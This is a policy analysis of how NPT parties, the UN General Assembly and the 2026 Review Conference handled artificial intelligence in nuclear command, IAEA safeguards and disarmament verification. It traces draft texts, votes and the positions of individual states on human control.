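The Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025, NPT/CONF.2026/PC.III/WP.35) contains the most detailed proposal. Alvira calls it the first document devoted to the subject within the NPT framework. Nine of its fourteen sponsors, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, are allies under American nuclear protection. Such governments have a strong interest in reliable command systems, and in this paper they did not ask any state to give up deterrence.

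The sponsors worried that AI in nuclear decision-making would lead people to misinterpret events, and they gave several possible causes. Designers might make a mistake, or someone might misuse or tamper with the system. The training data might be biased, so that a model trained mainly on one country's missile tests misinterpreted another country's. The system might also work as intended but interact badly with a conflict, for instance if two states' warning tools each classified the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack. This last danger is the hardest to detect in advance, because reviewing one country's software would not reveal it.

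The sponsors also warned of cyber intruders and anti-satellite weapons, which matter because many command systems depend on satellites for early warning, navigation and secure communications. They treated AI, cyber and anti-satellite risks in separate paragraphs, but the three might well occur together in a crisis. If an early-warning satellite stopped transmitting, officers might not know whether it had broken down, a hacker had disabled it or an enemy had attacked it. An AI tool that normally relied on the satellite would have to estimate the danger from the remaining data, just when its users most needed a reliable answer.

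The paper's best-known request is for human control, which the sponsors worded in three ways. In the passage on risks, they wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to keep people involved in and in control of any decision that "could lead to the use of a nuclear weapon". A paragraph later, they said that humans must always make decisions about "deployment or employment". But in the formal recommendations, they asked only for human control over "decisions to use nuclear weapons". The first wording covers a duty officer's decision to confirm a false alarm, since that could lead to nuclear use, but the last does not clearly cover it.

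The sponsors then welcomed both the three-state promise of 2022 and the Biden–Xi statement, although the 2022 promise covers far more. South Korea told the committee that the paper included its own broad request, which is a generous reading of the recommendation. The sponsors may have been ambiguous on purpose, because they hope to bring China and the United States to a common position and have little reason to point out how the two countries' promises differ.

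The sponsors also asked the nuclear-weapon states to refrain from "any attacks or interference" in other states' command systems. Each government has reason to want this from its rivals, but compliance would be hard to verify. Spying on a warning network can begin with the same intrusion as preparing to disable it, so a government that discovers an intrusion may not know its purpose. Some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which gives an opponent in a conventional war a reason to attack them. The sponsors did not say whether espionage counts as interference or how a state should treat shared satellites.

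The proposal for "fail-safe reviews" would require less of rival states, because no government would have to trust another or reveal a weakness to it. Each nuclear-weapon state that has not yet conducted a review would conduct an independent one that covers threats from new technology. Independence would be hard to achieve, though, because very few people outside a nuclear establishment have the clearance to examine its systems. The sponsors also wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to talk to each other and to non-nuclear-weapon states about how they keep their weapons safe.

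Finally, all parties, especially the five nuclear-weapon states, would report regularly on the steps they are taking or planning to reduce risks from emerging technologies. One of the five could report that it had completed a fail-safe review and describe the kinds of problem it looked for, without publishing the results. Other parties would at least learn whether a review had taken place. Reporting would make the other requests somewhat more useful, even if it did not verify that states had met them.

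The sponsors set no deadlines and did not define human control. They also devoted more of the paper to the benefits of new technology than to its dangers.

### How other groups treated the subject

Other coalitions gave AI much less space. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists 42 papers, and only the Stockholm Initiative's has emerging technologies in its title. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), or WP.32, does not mention AI in its fourteen pages. Its twelve sponsors put "minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities" eighth in a list of eleven risk reduction measures that deserve further work.

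This is the case even though Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands belong to both groups. The sponsors of WP.32 explained that they had largely drawn their recommendations from earlier papers, whose subjects included transparency, nuclear testing and education. They also had to agree on a text among countries as different as Poland, Mexico and Nigeria.

WP.32 is stronger on procedures that don't mention AI but could apply to it. The sponsors wanted each nuclear-weapon state to report at least twice in a review cycle, giving comparable figures on its weapons and describing its risk reduction measures. They also wanted each state to answer questions in an interactive session, where a delegate could ask about warning software. Their list of measures also includes taking weapons off alert and reducing the "entanglement" of nuclear and conventional weapons. Either could make a mistaken AI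 warning less dangerous.

| Text | Technology | What the nuclear-weapon states would do |
|---|---|---|
| Unadopted draft, 2022 | Emerging technologies | Discuss them with one another and other parties, and report |
| Chair's summary, 2024 | AI and offensive cyber capabilities | Do further work on the risks, in the view of "some" states |
| Stockholm Initiative, April 2025 | AI, cyber and anti-satellite weapons | Keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, leave others' command systems alone, review their own systems and report |
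| African Group, May 2025 | AI in managing nuclear weapons | Keep "full and meaningful" human control over weapons and delivery systems |
| Chair's recommendations, May 2025 | Emerging technologies | Reaffirm human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, March 2026 | "Disruptive new technologies" and cyber capacities | Work on minimising vulnerabilities |

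States also disagree about what risk reduction is for. In 2023, Austria and ten other states, most of which have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, submitted a paper on "measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons". Austria and others submitted another paper on nuclear risk, PC.II/WP.16, in 2024. The group that includes France, the United Kingdom and the United States titled its paper *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* and kept that title for the 2026 version, WP.12. The titles suggest that Austria's group sees the danger in the weapons themselves, while the other group sees it in conflict between states that have them.

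The practical measures in the second group's 2025 paper, such as communication lines that keep working in a crisis and more time for leaders to decide, would help in a false alarm whether a person or an AI system had caused it. But a state that sees nuclear weapons themselves as the source of the danger would still regard a perfectly supervised AI system as part of that danger. The New Agenda Coalition takes a similar view of risk reduction in its papers on disarmament. The two groups overlap, since Thailand sponsored both the 2023 Austrian paper and the second group's 2025 paper.

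### AI for nuclear inspectors

AI could also help the IAEA's inspectors. Their checks on nuclear material, called safeguards, produce more information than the agency's staff can easily study. Governments declare their material and sites, and the agency adds inspection results, camera footage, satellite pictures, scientific papers, trade information and news reports. Alvira says the agency's regular budget is stagnant while its workload is growing.

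One obvious use of AI is checking satellite pictures for changes at a site. Analysts now do much of this work by hand and can usually cover only some of the world's nuclear facilities. A deep learning model could compare two pictures of the same site, taken months apart, and mark what had changed. It would first need training on pictures in which people had labelled new buildings, roads or excavations. The model could search many sites and pass the most suspicious to an analyst, who would judge whether a new building was an undeclared enrichment plant or a warehouse. It would produce false alarms, because snow, shadows and a different camera angle can also make two pictures look different.

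Language models could do similar work on text. A keyword search for a nuclear material may return thousands of irrelevant articles and miss an important one that uses another term or language. Software that translates documents and sorts them by meaning could find such articles. It could also transcribe audio and video.

Camera footage is the clearest use for anomaly detection, which means learning what normal activity looks like and flagging departures from it. The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021. In a storage facility for used reactor fuel, most frames show either no activity or a crane moving a container on a declared date. A model could learn these patterns and flag a container that moves at an unexpected time.

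As an invented example, suppose a camera system records a million frames, ten of which show an undeclared movement of fuel. A model finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand ordinary frames. The inspector then has about 1,009 frames to review instead of a million. But only nine of those show anything wrong, so each flag has less than a 1 per cent chance of being right. The model also missed one of the ten frames, which the inspector might now never see.

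A flag like this is a good reason to check a picture, but not to accuse a government. If the inspector can see the container, the model's reasoning hardly matters, because the picture is the evidence. Problems are more likely when a model combines hundreds of weak signals, such as electricity use, research papers and shipments, into one score for a whole country, because there may be no single picture or document to examine. If the agency then asked for access to a site, the government could refuse on the grounds that nobody can explain the score.

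The government's complaint might be fair, because a model trained mainly on data from facilities in a few countries could flag unfamiliar but innocent practices elsewhere as suspicious. The parties stressed in 2024 that the IAEA should work in an impartial, technically based and non-discriminatory way, and an unexplained score would make that hard to demonstrate. But a government with something to hide could make the same complaint. The stakes are high in either case, because the IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

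Alvira also warns that an AI model trained on the confidential information member states give the IAEA might reveal some of it. She adds that it is unclear who would be responsible for an error, or what legal standing a conclusion would have if AI had contributed to it. She argues that AI should be a "smart aid" to inspectors and should not replace their judgment. The agency already uses a robot in roughly this way. The robot floats on storage pools to check used fuel and is not yet fully autonomous.

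### AI for verifying disarmament

The Stockholm Initiative also hopes that AI could help verify disarmament. Its members suggest using algorithms to search satellite and sensor data for possible treaty violations and to simulate the effects of different arsenal cuts. With real-time data from remote sensors, inspectors might need fewer visits. A model could, for example, compare pictures of a missile base with the number of launchers a government had declared and flag any discrepancy.

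Checking a warhead is harder than counting launchers because an inspector has to confirm that an object is a real warhead before a state dismantles it, without learning how it works. One established idea is to measure the object's radiation behind an "information barrier", a device that hides the measurements and shows only whether they match the expected pattern. AI might recognise such patterns better than simpler software, but it would have very few examples to learn from, all of them secret.

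If the device displays "no match", the state may have presented a fake, the warhead may have aged, or the detector may be faulty. The inspector cannot examine the measurements to find out which, because the barrier is there to hide them. A model that nobody can explain would add another possible cause and make it easier for each side to accuse the other of rigging the test. Russia opposes writing "explainability" into international agreements on military AI, but it could reasonably demand an explanation if the device displayed "no match" for a genuine Russian warhead.

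Governments disagree about whether to do this technical work before they have a treaty to verify. Many non-nuclear-weapon states support it, and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative welcomed a UN group of scientific and technical experts on verification that the General Assembly established in December 2025. But at the 2024 session, one state said such discussions were premature because they lacked value without a clear understanding of the treaty's key provisions. This objection is sensible when applied to designing a complete system, but less so when applied to testing whether a detector or an algorithm works at all.

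There is little evidence so far that AI improves transparency. Alvira writes that work on disarmament verification has already shown how it can, and cites the Stockholm Initiative. But the Initiative's members made that claim about "emerging technologies" in general. Alvira herself observes that diplomats often use the two terms interchangeably, and doing so here makes AI look more proven than it is.

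### Whether to begin with the easier uses

Alvira mainly argues that the parties should begin with technical uses of AI, especially in safeguards. She expects the nuclear-weapon states to resist detailed talks on command systems because they regard them as a national security matter. The review process is already overloaded with disputes. However, all parties should benefit from more efficient inspections, and the IAEA is already working with AI. If diplomats and scientists got used to discussing AI in safeguards, they would be better prepared to discuss its use in nuclear command once governments were willing.

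She calls this "depoliticising" AI and anticipates the objection that AI is inherently political. She answers that governments would keep their political differences but choose applications they can separate from them for now. For the 2026 conference, she recommended an independent group of experts, briefings by the IAEA and regular meetings between diplomats and scientists. She also wanted the review process to have a mandate to assess new technology.

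Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Alvira quotes, is more cautious. She warned in 2024 that official multilateral talks on AI and nuclear weapons could be unproductive or even weaken the existing consensus on reducing nuclear risks. She too favoured narrow technical topics, including satellite image analysis and ways to settle disputes over its results. Alvira sees merit in this warning but thinks that a review process that ignored AI to protect consensus would no longer reflect the dangers it is supposed to address.

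The obvious objection to Alvira's plan is that it covers AI in safeguards, where a mistake might cause a diplomatic quarrel, but not in warning systems, where a mistake could contribute to a nuclear war. The plan would also place most of the new scrutiny on states without nuclear weapons, because safeguards cover all their nuclear material, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at civilian sites they have volunteered. Alvira acknowledges that many non-nuclear-weapon states are wary of strengthening non-proliferation without matching progress on disarmament.

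The technical uses are also not always as separate as Alvira hopes. The Stockholm Initiative praises satellites for precisely tracking missile movements, which would help to verify a treaty but would also help a military planner who wanted to destroy the missiles. China and Russia are unlikely to see better tools for finding mobile launchers as a neutral contribution to arms control. Cameras in fuel stores do not raise this problem, so her case is stronger for safeguards than for disarmament.

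The 2026 conference gives the objection some support. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* reports that by the last draft, the president had removed the harder subject, the call for human control, but kept the easier one, a reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. This was hardly a fair test of Alvira's plan, which depends on years of technical work that had not begun.

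Better safeguards are worth having even if they never lead to talks on nuclear command. If the IAEA adopts more AI, it will need rules on what an inspector must see, and how long they may take, before acting on a machine's warning. Such rules would at least provide a worked example of "meaningful human control", a term China and Russia object to because nobody has defined it. The rules would not transfer directly to a nuclear command system, because a leader facing a reported attack cannot wait a week for a second picture, as an inspector usually can.

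## The 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of those systems. None of the five nuclear-weapon states voted for it, although four of them had already promised some form of human control. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

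### Why Mexico went to the General Assembly

One determined government can block a text in the NPT review process, as the Preparatory Committee showed again in May 2025, when its paragraph on human control ended up only in a working paper in the chair's name. In the General Assembly, by contrast, no state has a veto. A resolution needs a majority of the states that vote yes or no, or two-thirds on questions the Assembly considers important. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also vote there, though they take no part in agreements among the NPT parties.

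Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025. On 30 October, its delegate presented the draft to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the delegate said that states had often raised the subject in disarmament forums and that the Assembly now had to start addressing it. The delegate also stressed that the draft would cost nothing and create no new mechanism. This removed one possible objection, since at the same session the United States voted against a new group of experts on disarmament verification, partly because of its cost.

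Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta sponsored the draft with Mexico, and ten more states, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, joined them later. The six original sponsors all belong to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the five nuclear-weapon states reject. The sponsors left that treaty out of the draft, presumably to attract states that have not joined it.

### The resolution clause by clause

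The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has nine preambular paragraphs, which give reasons, and four operative ones, which make requests. The first preambular paragraph calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and the second recalls a 1978 appeal to all states to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war. The third calls for urgent measures to reduce nuclear risk but affirms that they are "not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". The fourth notes that states are increasingly using AI in military systems.

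The resolution's next two paragraphs warn that AI could weaken human control, distort the information leaders act on and shorten the time they have, especially when they are deciding whether to launch. AI systems could also malfunction, be hacked or reproduce biases in their data and design. The systems might then "hallucinate", meaning produce confident but false output, and contribute to an accidental or unauthorised nuclear strike.

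Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about technical flaws. Its delegate said the paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)). The first criticism is fair, because hackers break into ordinary software too. The second is weaker, since the sponsors wrote only that flawed outputs "could" lead to such an incident.

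The seventh and eighth paragraphs take note of the Biden–Xi statement and of the promise to keep humans involved in all actions critical to nuclear decisions. In UN usage, "taking note" implies neither approval nor disapproval. The sponsors attributed the promise to France and the United Kingdom alone, although the United States had made it with them in 2022. The ninth paragraph covers AI's possible benefits for verifying disarmament and reducing risk.

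In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Despite the strong verb, the resolution is a non-binding recommendation. It applies to the systems and not only to the decision to use a weapon, so read literally, it covers satellites, radars and data fusion, which the Biden–Xi statement leaves out. But the sponsors did not define "control" or "oversight", or say whether every step needs both. A government could therefore argue that an officer's hurried approval of a machine's estimate is enough.

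The most useful request is in the second operative paragraph, which urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and oversight. To comply, a state would have to explain how it keeps humans in control as well as promise that it does. The policies should also affirm that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The word "initiate" is unclear, because an AI system that raises an alarm could be said to initiate a decision even though a leader makes it. States would then inform "relevant forums" of their measures, but only voluntarily and without harming national security.

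It is also unclear which countries the resolution means by "nuclear-weapon States". In the NPT, the term covers only the five states that the treaty recognizes as such. If the resolution uses it that way, the request to publish policies does not cover India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, and the sponsors lost one advantage of going to the General Assembly. India, however, called itself a nuclear-weapon state during the same debate.

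The third operative paragraph stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures. It asks states to develop them in existing disarmament bodies and in "meetings of parties to relevant treaties", which would include the NPT Review Conference. The fourth puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

### What the sponsors gave up

The committee and the plenary voted on the draft of 16 October without a formal revision, so the main bargaining took place before that date. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text "had to give up on a considerable portion" of its ambition on disarmament and risk reduction. Egypt wanted states to consider AI in the entire life cycle of nuclear weapons, presumably including design and maintenance. Egypt and Zimbabwe also objected to the word "possible" in the title because they consider the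 risks already real.

Switzerland praised Mexico for narrowing and balancing the text to broaden support. Japan also valued the revisions but abstained. The changes seem to have helped with some undecided states but did not win over any of the five nuclear-weapon states. Egypt complained that they "still elected to turn their back".

Even supporters of the resolution disagreed about its content. Iran commended the draft for underscoring the need for "meaningful human control", although the draft does not contain that phrase.

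### The votes

France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States requested votes on the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the totals below, listed as yes, no and abstain. The last two rows show other resolutions from the same session.

| Text | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
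| AI in nuclear command: paragraph on technical flaws | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| AI in nuclear command: paragraph on the 2026 agenda | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |
| AI in nuclear command: whole text | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
| AI in the military domain: whole text | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons: whole text | 121–44–12 | 119–45–12 |

According to the United Nations, nine states voted against the resolution in the plenary: France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis by the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026), reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained.

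The resolution on AI in nuclear command had almost the same number of supporters as the one on the ban treaty, but far fewer opponents. Many governments that reject the ban treaty evidently did not want to vote against human control. Japan, for example, voted against the ban treaty resolution but abstained on the AI one, although it had co-sponsored the Stockholm Initiative's request for human control earlier that year.

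More than 40 states abstained even on the paragraph proposing to discuss the subject again in 2026. A state that agreed with the principle but disliked the wording could have supported that paragraph as a chance to improve the text a year later.

### Why states that promise human control did not vote for it

Of the states that voted against the resolution, Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate told the committee that the subject was extremely sensitive and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main ones to discuss it. The delegate also said that separating AI in nuclear command from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that the initiative was premature because states had no shared definition of AI or human control. Without one, the delegate argued, any commitment would be "speculative" and open to different interpretations.

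The point about strategic stability is a good one, because a state could comply fully with the resolution and still use AI to track its rival's mobile missiles. Kimball, who wants much stricter rules than Russia does, warns that such tracking could encourage pre-emptive strikes. But the need to negotiate about more uses of AI is a weak reason to oppose a rule about one of them.

Russia is also right that the terms are undefined. India made a similar complaint when it abstained, and Switzerland, which voted yes, said the text did not consider what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Vladislav Chernavskikh of SIPRI told the news agency IPS that states broadly agree on keeping human control but not on what it means in practice (*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026)). He proposed that the nuclear-weapon states formally recognise the principle and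 work out what it requires, and called this one of the first steps towards reducing the risk.

The resolution's third operative paragraph contains much the same request. Russia thus opposed a text meant to develop the common understanding that Russia said was missing. Russia preferred talks among states with nuclear weapons, but in mid-2026 the major nuclear-armed states still had no active talks on human control.

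France delivered a joint explanation of vote for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three states began by calling the NPT the foundation for disarmament and endorsing an incremental approach to disarmament. These general positions do not explain their opposition to the resolution, since asking states to publish policies on human control is itself a very small step. The resolution's wording suggests some more specific reasons, though these are inferences.

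The three states' promise covers only "critical" actions, but the resolution has no such qualifier. Governments with partly automated early warning might not want to accept a demand for control over the whole system. The three might also have objected to letting a majority of states without nuclear weapons set rules for nuclear command. The request to publish policies was probably less of a problem, since they had already published theirs, though with little detail on how they apply them.

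The Indian think tank ORF similarly argues in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) that the major nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid future commitments that could constrain them. The paper reprints a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, who found that American, Chinese and Russian sources all describe uses for AI in early warning and command. Governments that expect to benefit from these tools have a reason to avoid such commitments, even if they do not intend to let a machine order a launch.

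The United States had a broader objection to the companion resolution on military AI. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States said the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. It had supported a similar resolution in 2024. Its vote on nuclear command fits this new policy, but the policy cannot explain the French and British votes. Neither country opposed the companion resolution, so their concern seems to have been specific to the nuclear text.

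China abstained on the AI resolution, although the text quoted China's own agreement with the United States. During the committee's debate on a Japanese resolution, China repeated its view that transparency should be voluntary. The AI resolution partly meets that condition, because it makes reporting to other states voluntary, but it also urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies. China may have abstained for that reason, or because the resolution extends human control well beyond the decision that Xi and Biden had discussed.

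India and Japan wanted more attention to the benefits. India told the committee that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. But it also said that AI might improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) gives some support to this concern, since it finds many of the risks and benefits "heavily interconnected".

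The resolution does not prohibit AI in nuclear command. It expressly refers to command systems that use AI and asks that humans control them. The text said too little about the benefits of AI, which was a weakness, but a government could object to this and still support the resolution. Australia and Switzerland were among the states that wanted more on the benefits, and both voted yes.

### The 2024 Blueprint for Action

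The 2024 Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeats the three states' 2022 promise. Roughly 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not Russia or China.

The American and British governments accepted demanding language on human control in one document and voted against a text on the same subject a year later. Differences between the two documents might explain this. The blueprint used wording the two governments had helped to write, and states endorsed it voluntarily, while the resolution was a demand from the Assembly and covered whole command systems. The United States had also changed president in between.

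The blueprint does not define human control or set up a way to check it. Unlike the resolution, it does not ask nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on their command systems. It covers military AI as a whole, and nuclear weapons are only one of its subjects. Kimball thinks this wide scope limits what the summits can do about nuclear command, and he notes that they lack American, Russian and Chinese support. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026.

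### What a majority can do

Mexico took about five months to go from its first consultations to an adopted resolution, while the NPT parties had discussed emerging technologies since at least 2022 without adopting anything on them. Governments also had to take a public position in the vote. Under consensus, a state can let another government block a text and never explain its own view. In the First Committee, India and Japan had to choose how to vote, and both gave reasons that supporters can try to answer in a later draft.

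However, a majority cannot make the nuclear-weapon states cooperate. In the same debate, Russia opposed the group of experts on disarmament verification, saying that it would not take part and that anything the group produced without Russian experts would carry no authority for Russia. Non-nuclear-weapon states could likewise agree on a definition of human control by an overwhelming vote, and the governments that run nuclear command systems could ignore it. Consensus gives those governments a veto, but they would find it harder to disown any text they did accept.

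RSIS is more optimistic, saying the resolution established "a key platform for ongoing multilateral dialogue". That seems generous for a resolution that set up no meetings and requested no report. The companion resolution did more for dialogue, leading to three days of talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes these as the first such gathering under UN auspices, but Kimball calls them inconclusive.

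In May 2026, the president of the NPT Review Conference dropped a call for human control from his draft, so the conference did not adopt even a weaker version of the resolution's main demand. The subject returned to the General Assembly's agenda that autumn, but this did not oblige anyone to propose a new text. By early December there were no widely known reports of a second resolution on nuclear command, although votes in the First Committee often attract little attention.

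The 75 states that have ratified the ban treaty ended their December 2026 conference in New York by calling for nuclear weapons to remain under human control because of the risks of AI, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend.

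## How the AI paragraph was drafted and deleted at the 2026 Review Conference

The conference president, Do Hung Viet, included a call for human control over nuclear weapons in his zero draft of the outcome document on 6 May 2026, added a reference to artificial intelligence on 13 May and removed both on 21 May. Russia had called the language unnecessary. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly because of a sentence about Iran.

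### Human control in the zero draft

Governments were discussing AI before they had a draft to amend. In Main Committee I, which handles disarmament, the British delegate read a joint statement with France and the United States. According to a transcript from the United Nations (2026), the three states repeated their 2022 promise of human control over all actions critical to a nuclear decision, and added that nobody should ever delegate to AI the ultimate decision to use nuclear weapons.

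Costa Rica's delegate spoke next and argued that AI in command systems shortens decision time, adds risks of miscalculation and weakens human oversight. In Costa Rica's view, international humanitarian law requires humans to make decisions that affect people's lives and dignity, so human control over the use of nuclear weapons is already a legal obligation. The three nuclear-weapon states treat it only as a policy. Costa Rica asked the conference to agree on concrete measures and added that managing risk does not release anyone from the duty to disarm.

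Viet's zero draft followed on 6 May. In it he called for effectively maintaining human control over nuclear weapons at all times, according to the Arms Control Association. He also asked for measures to reduce the risks that emerging technologies create for nuclear weapons. Two of these risks, according to the United Nations, are the "entanglement" of conventional and strategic forces, as when both rely on the same satellite, and interference with communications and command systems. The zero draft did not yet mention AI by name.

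Many states supported the language on human control. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), a commentary published by APLN, a network of nuclear policy experts in the Asia-Pacific, describes the support as unusually broad. It lists the Non-Aligned Movement (a group of about 120 mostly developing countries), Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea as having endorsed some version of the language. Cambodia's delegate said that a state cannot delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. The three nuclear-weapon states had said almost the same thing in the committee.

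These governments agree on little else about nuclear weapons. South Korea relies on American nuclear protection, while many members of the Non-Aligned Movement think such arrangements undermine the treaty. Mexico had sponsored the General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command the previous autumn. Switzerland was leading a group of middle powers that wanted a detailed framework for risk reduction. Governments could support human control whether they thought nuclear deterrence was necessary or opposed it.

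Some delegations told the conference that the zero draft did not deal sufficiently with AI in command systems or with the effect of new technology on a crisis. Others wanted it to require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure effective human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This requirement would have made particular governments responsible, and it would have covered the decision to use the weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

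### Artificial intelligence by name

Viet responded to these requests in Rev.1, which he circulated on the evening of 13 May. According to the Arms Control Association, paragraph 60 now mentioned "the risks related to nuclear weapons and emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence". The failed 2022 draft had mentioned only emerging technologies, so the new wording would have made it harder for a government to discuss cyber tools and leave AI out.

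Delegations commented on Rev.1 on 14 and 15 May. China objected to a paragraph on widening arms control to all five nuclear-weapon states. The United States and Russia opposed a call for no-first-use policies, and France would not accept a reference to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. France and Russia objected to new wording about the urgency of disarmament. The Arms Control Association's account of those two days contains no objection from any of the five to paragraph 60, the AI paragraph, although Russia opposed the AI language at some point before Viet removed it.

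The language was strongest in Rev.2, which Viet circulated on Sunday, 17 May. He called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", as quoted by Elbahtimy, and still wanted states to reduce the risks from AI. The word "full" does not appear in the Arms Control Association's summary of the zero draft, so Viet may have added it in response to states that wanted a firmer text. He used "effective" rather than "meaningful", the adjective that China and Russia had opposed for two years in earlier debates, although "effective" is no better defined.

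| Text | Date | Human control and AI | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times; measures against risks from emerging technologies | Criticism of Iran by name; concern about attacks on its nuclear facilities |
| Rev.1 | 13 May | Risks from emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" | Softer criticism; support for a diplomatic solution; no mention of the attacks on Iran |
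| Rev.2 | 17 May | "Full and effective" human control; measures against risks from AI | Support for a diplomatic solution |
| Rev.3 | 21 May | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" | "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" |
| Rev.4 | 22 May | As in Rev.3 | The same sentence, in a bracketed paragraph |

### Why the public debate stalled

Viet wanted delegates to negotiate in the three Main Committees instead of restating their positions, so he gave them a short text early. The zero draft ran to 13 pages, with 16 paragraphs of preamble and 91 operative paragraphs, while the 2022 draft had 289 paragraphs. Viet concentrated on general principles and avoided known red lines. Elbahtimy judged the result "low on ambition and energy", but it gave delegations less to fight over.

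Governments proposed many conflicting amendments that reflected their national positions. The committees met in open session, and the Arms Control Association reports that many delegations used their speeches to restate preferences they knew others would reject. By the end of the third week, none of the committees had agreed on substantive recommendations. Each adopted a procedural report and left the text to Viet and the plenary.

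On Monday, 18 May, Viet asked the plenary to comment on Rev.2 one paragraph at a time, starting with the preamble. The afternoon session lasted almost three and a half hours. The transcript, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), shows that discussion was slow even on subjects much less sensitive than nuclear command.

Two of the paragraphs concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Australia wanted to add that states must exercise their right to such uses in conformity with all the treaty's provisions. Japan, Germany, France and others supported some form of this addition. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, pointed out that one of the paragraphs repeated Article IV. Russia said that any addition to the other would amount to reinterpreting the treaty. The Dutch delegate replied that if the conference could only repeat the treaty, it would have finished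 in the first week. Viet said that, as he understood it, everything in the document was already in conformity with the treaty.

The wording mattered because Australia and its supporters wanted to tie nuclear energy to inspections, while Egypt feared that the extra words would make the right to it conditional. But neither side had a reason to concede while the debate was confined to one paragraph. Egypt might have accepted more on inspections in return for more on disarmament if delegates had been allowed to discuss both at once. Elbahtimy sees this as the basic flaw in the method. Governments care far more about a few issues than about the rest, so they reach agreement by trading across the whole text, and nobody wants to settle one paragraph before seeing the others.

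The preamble was still unfinished after two full sessions. On Tuesday, Viet held a brief meeting and then moved the talks into private session, without broadcasts, campaigners or international organisations. According to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026), some parties had requested this. They probably wanted to avoid making concessions on UN television, because their diplomats would have to explain them at home before knowing what they would get in return.

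The decision also left a gap in the public record on AI. Reaching Critical Will's account of the reading stops at paragraph 14. The AI language was in paragraph 60 of Rev.1, and Viet kept the same order of subjects in Rev.2, so the plenary did not reach it in public. He removed the language some time between Tuesday's closure and the early hours of Thursday.

### What Rev.3 left

Viet circulated Rev.3 early on 21 May and told a short plenary that it was his best effort at a time when "divergences seem to outnumber convergences". He asked the parties to stop improving individual paragraphs and decide whether they could accept the text as a whole, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 8* (2026). He would hold no further reading of the text in plenary but remained available for private consultations.

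Viet had cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 and the preamble from 19 paragraphs to seven. He had replaced the call for human control and the reference to AI with an item in a list of risk reduction topics: "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". The five nuclear-weapon states were now only to "explore voluntary measures" on strategic risk, and he added that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures".

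A government could have satisfied the new wording by sending an official to a seminar on satellite imagery, without saying anything about AI, its command system, or who decides on a launch. Discussing the benefits of a technology is reasonable, and several non-nuclear-weapon states had asked for that in 2025, but they had wanted it alongside a promise of human control.

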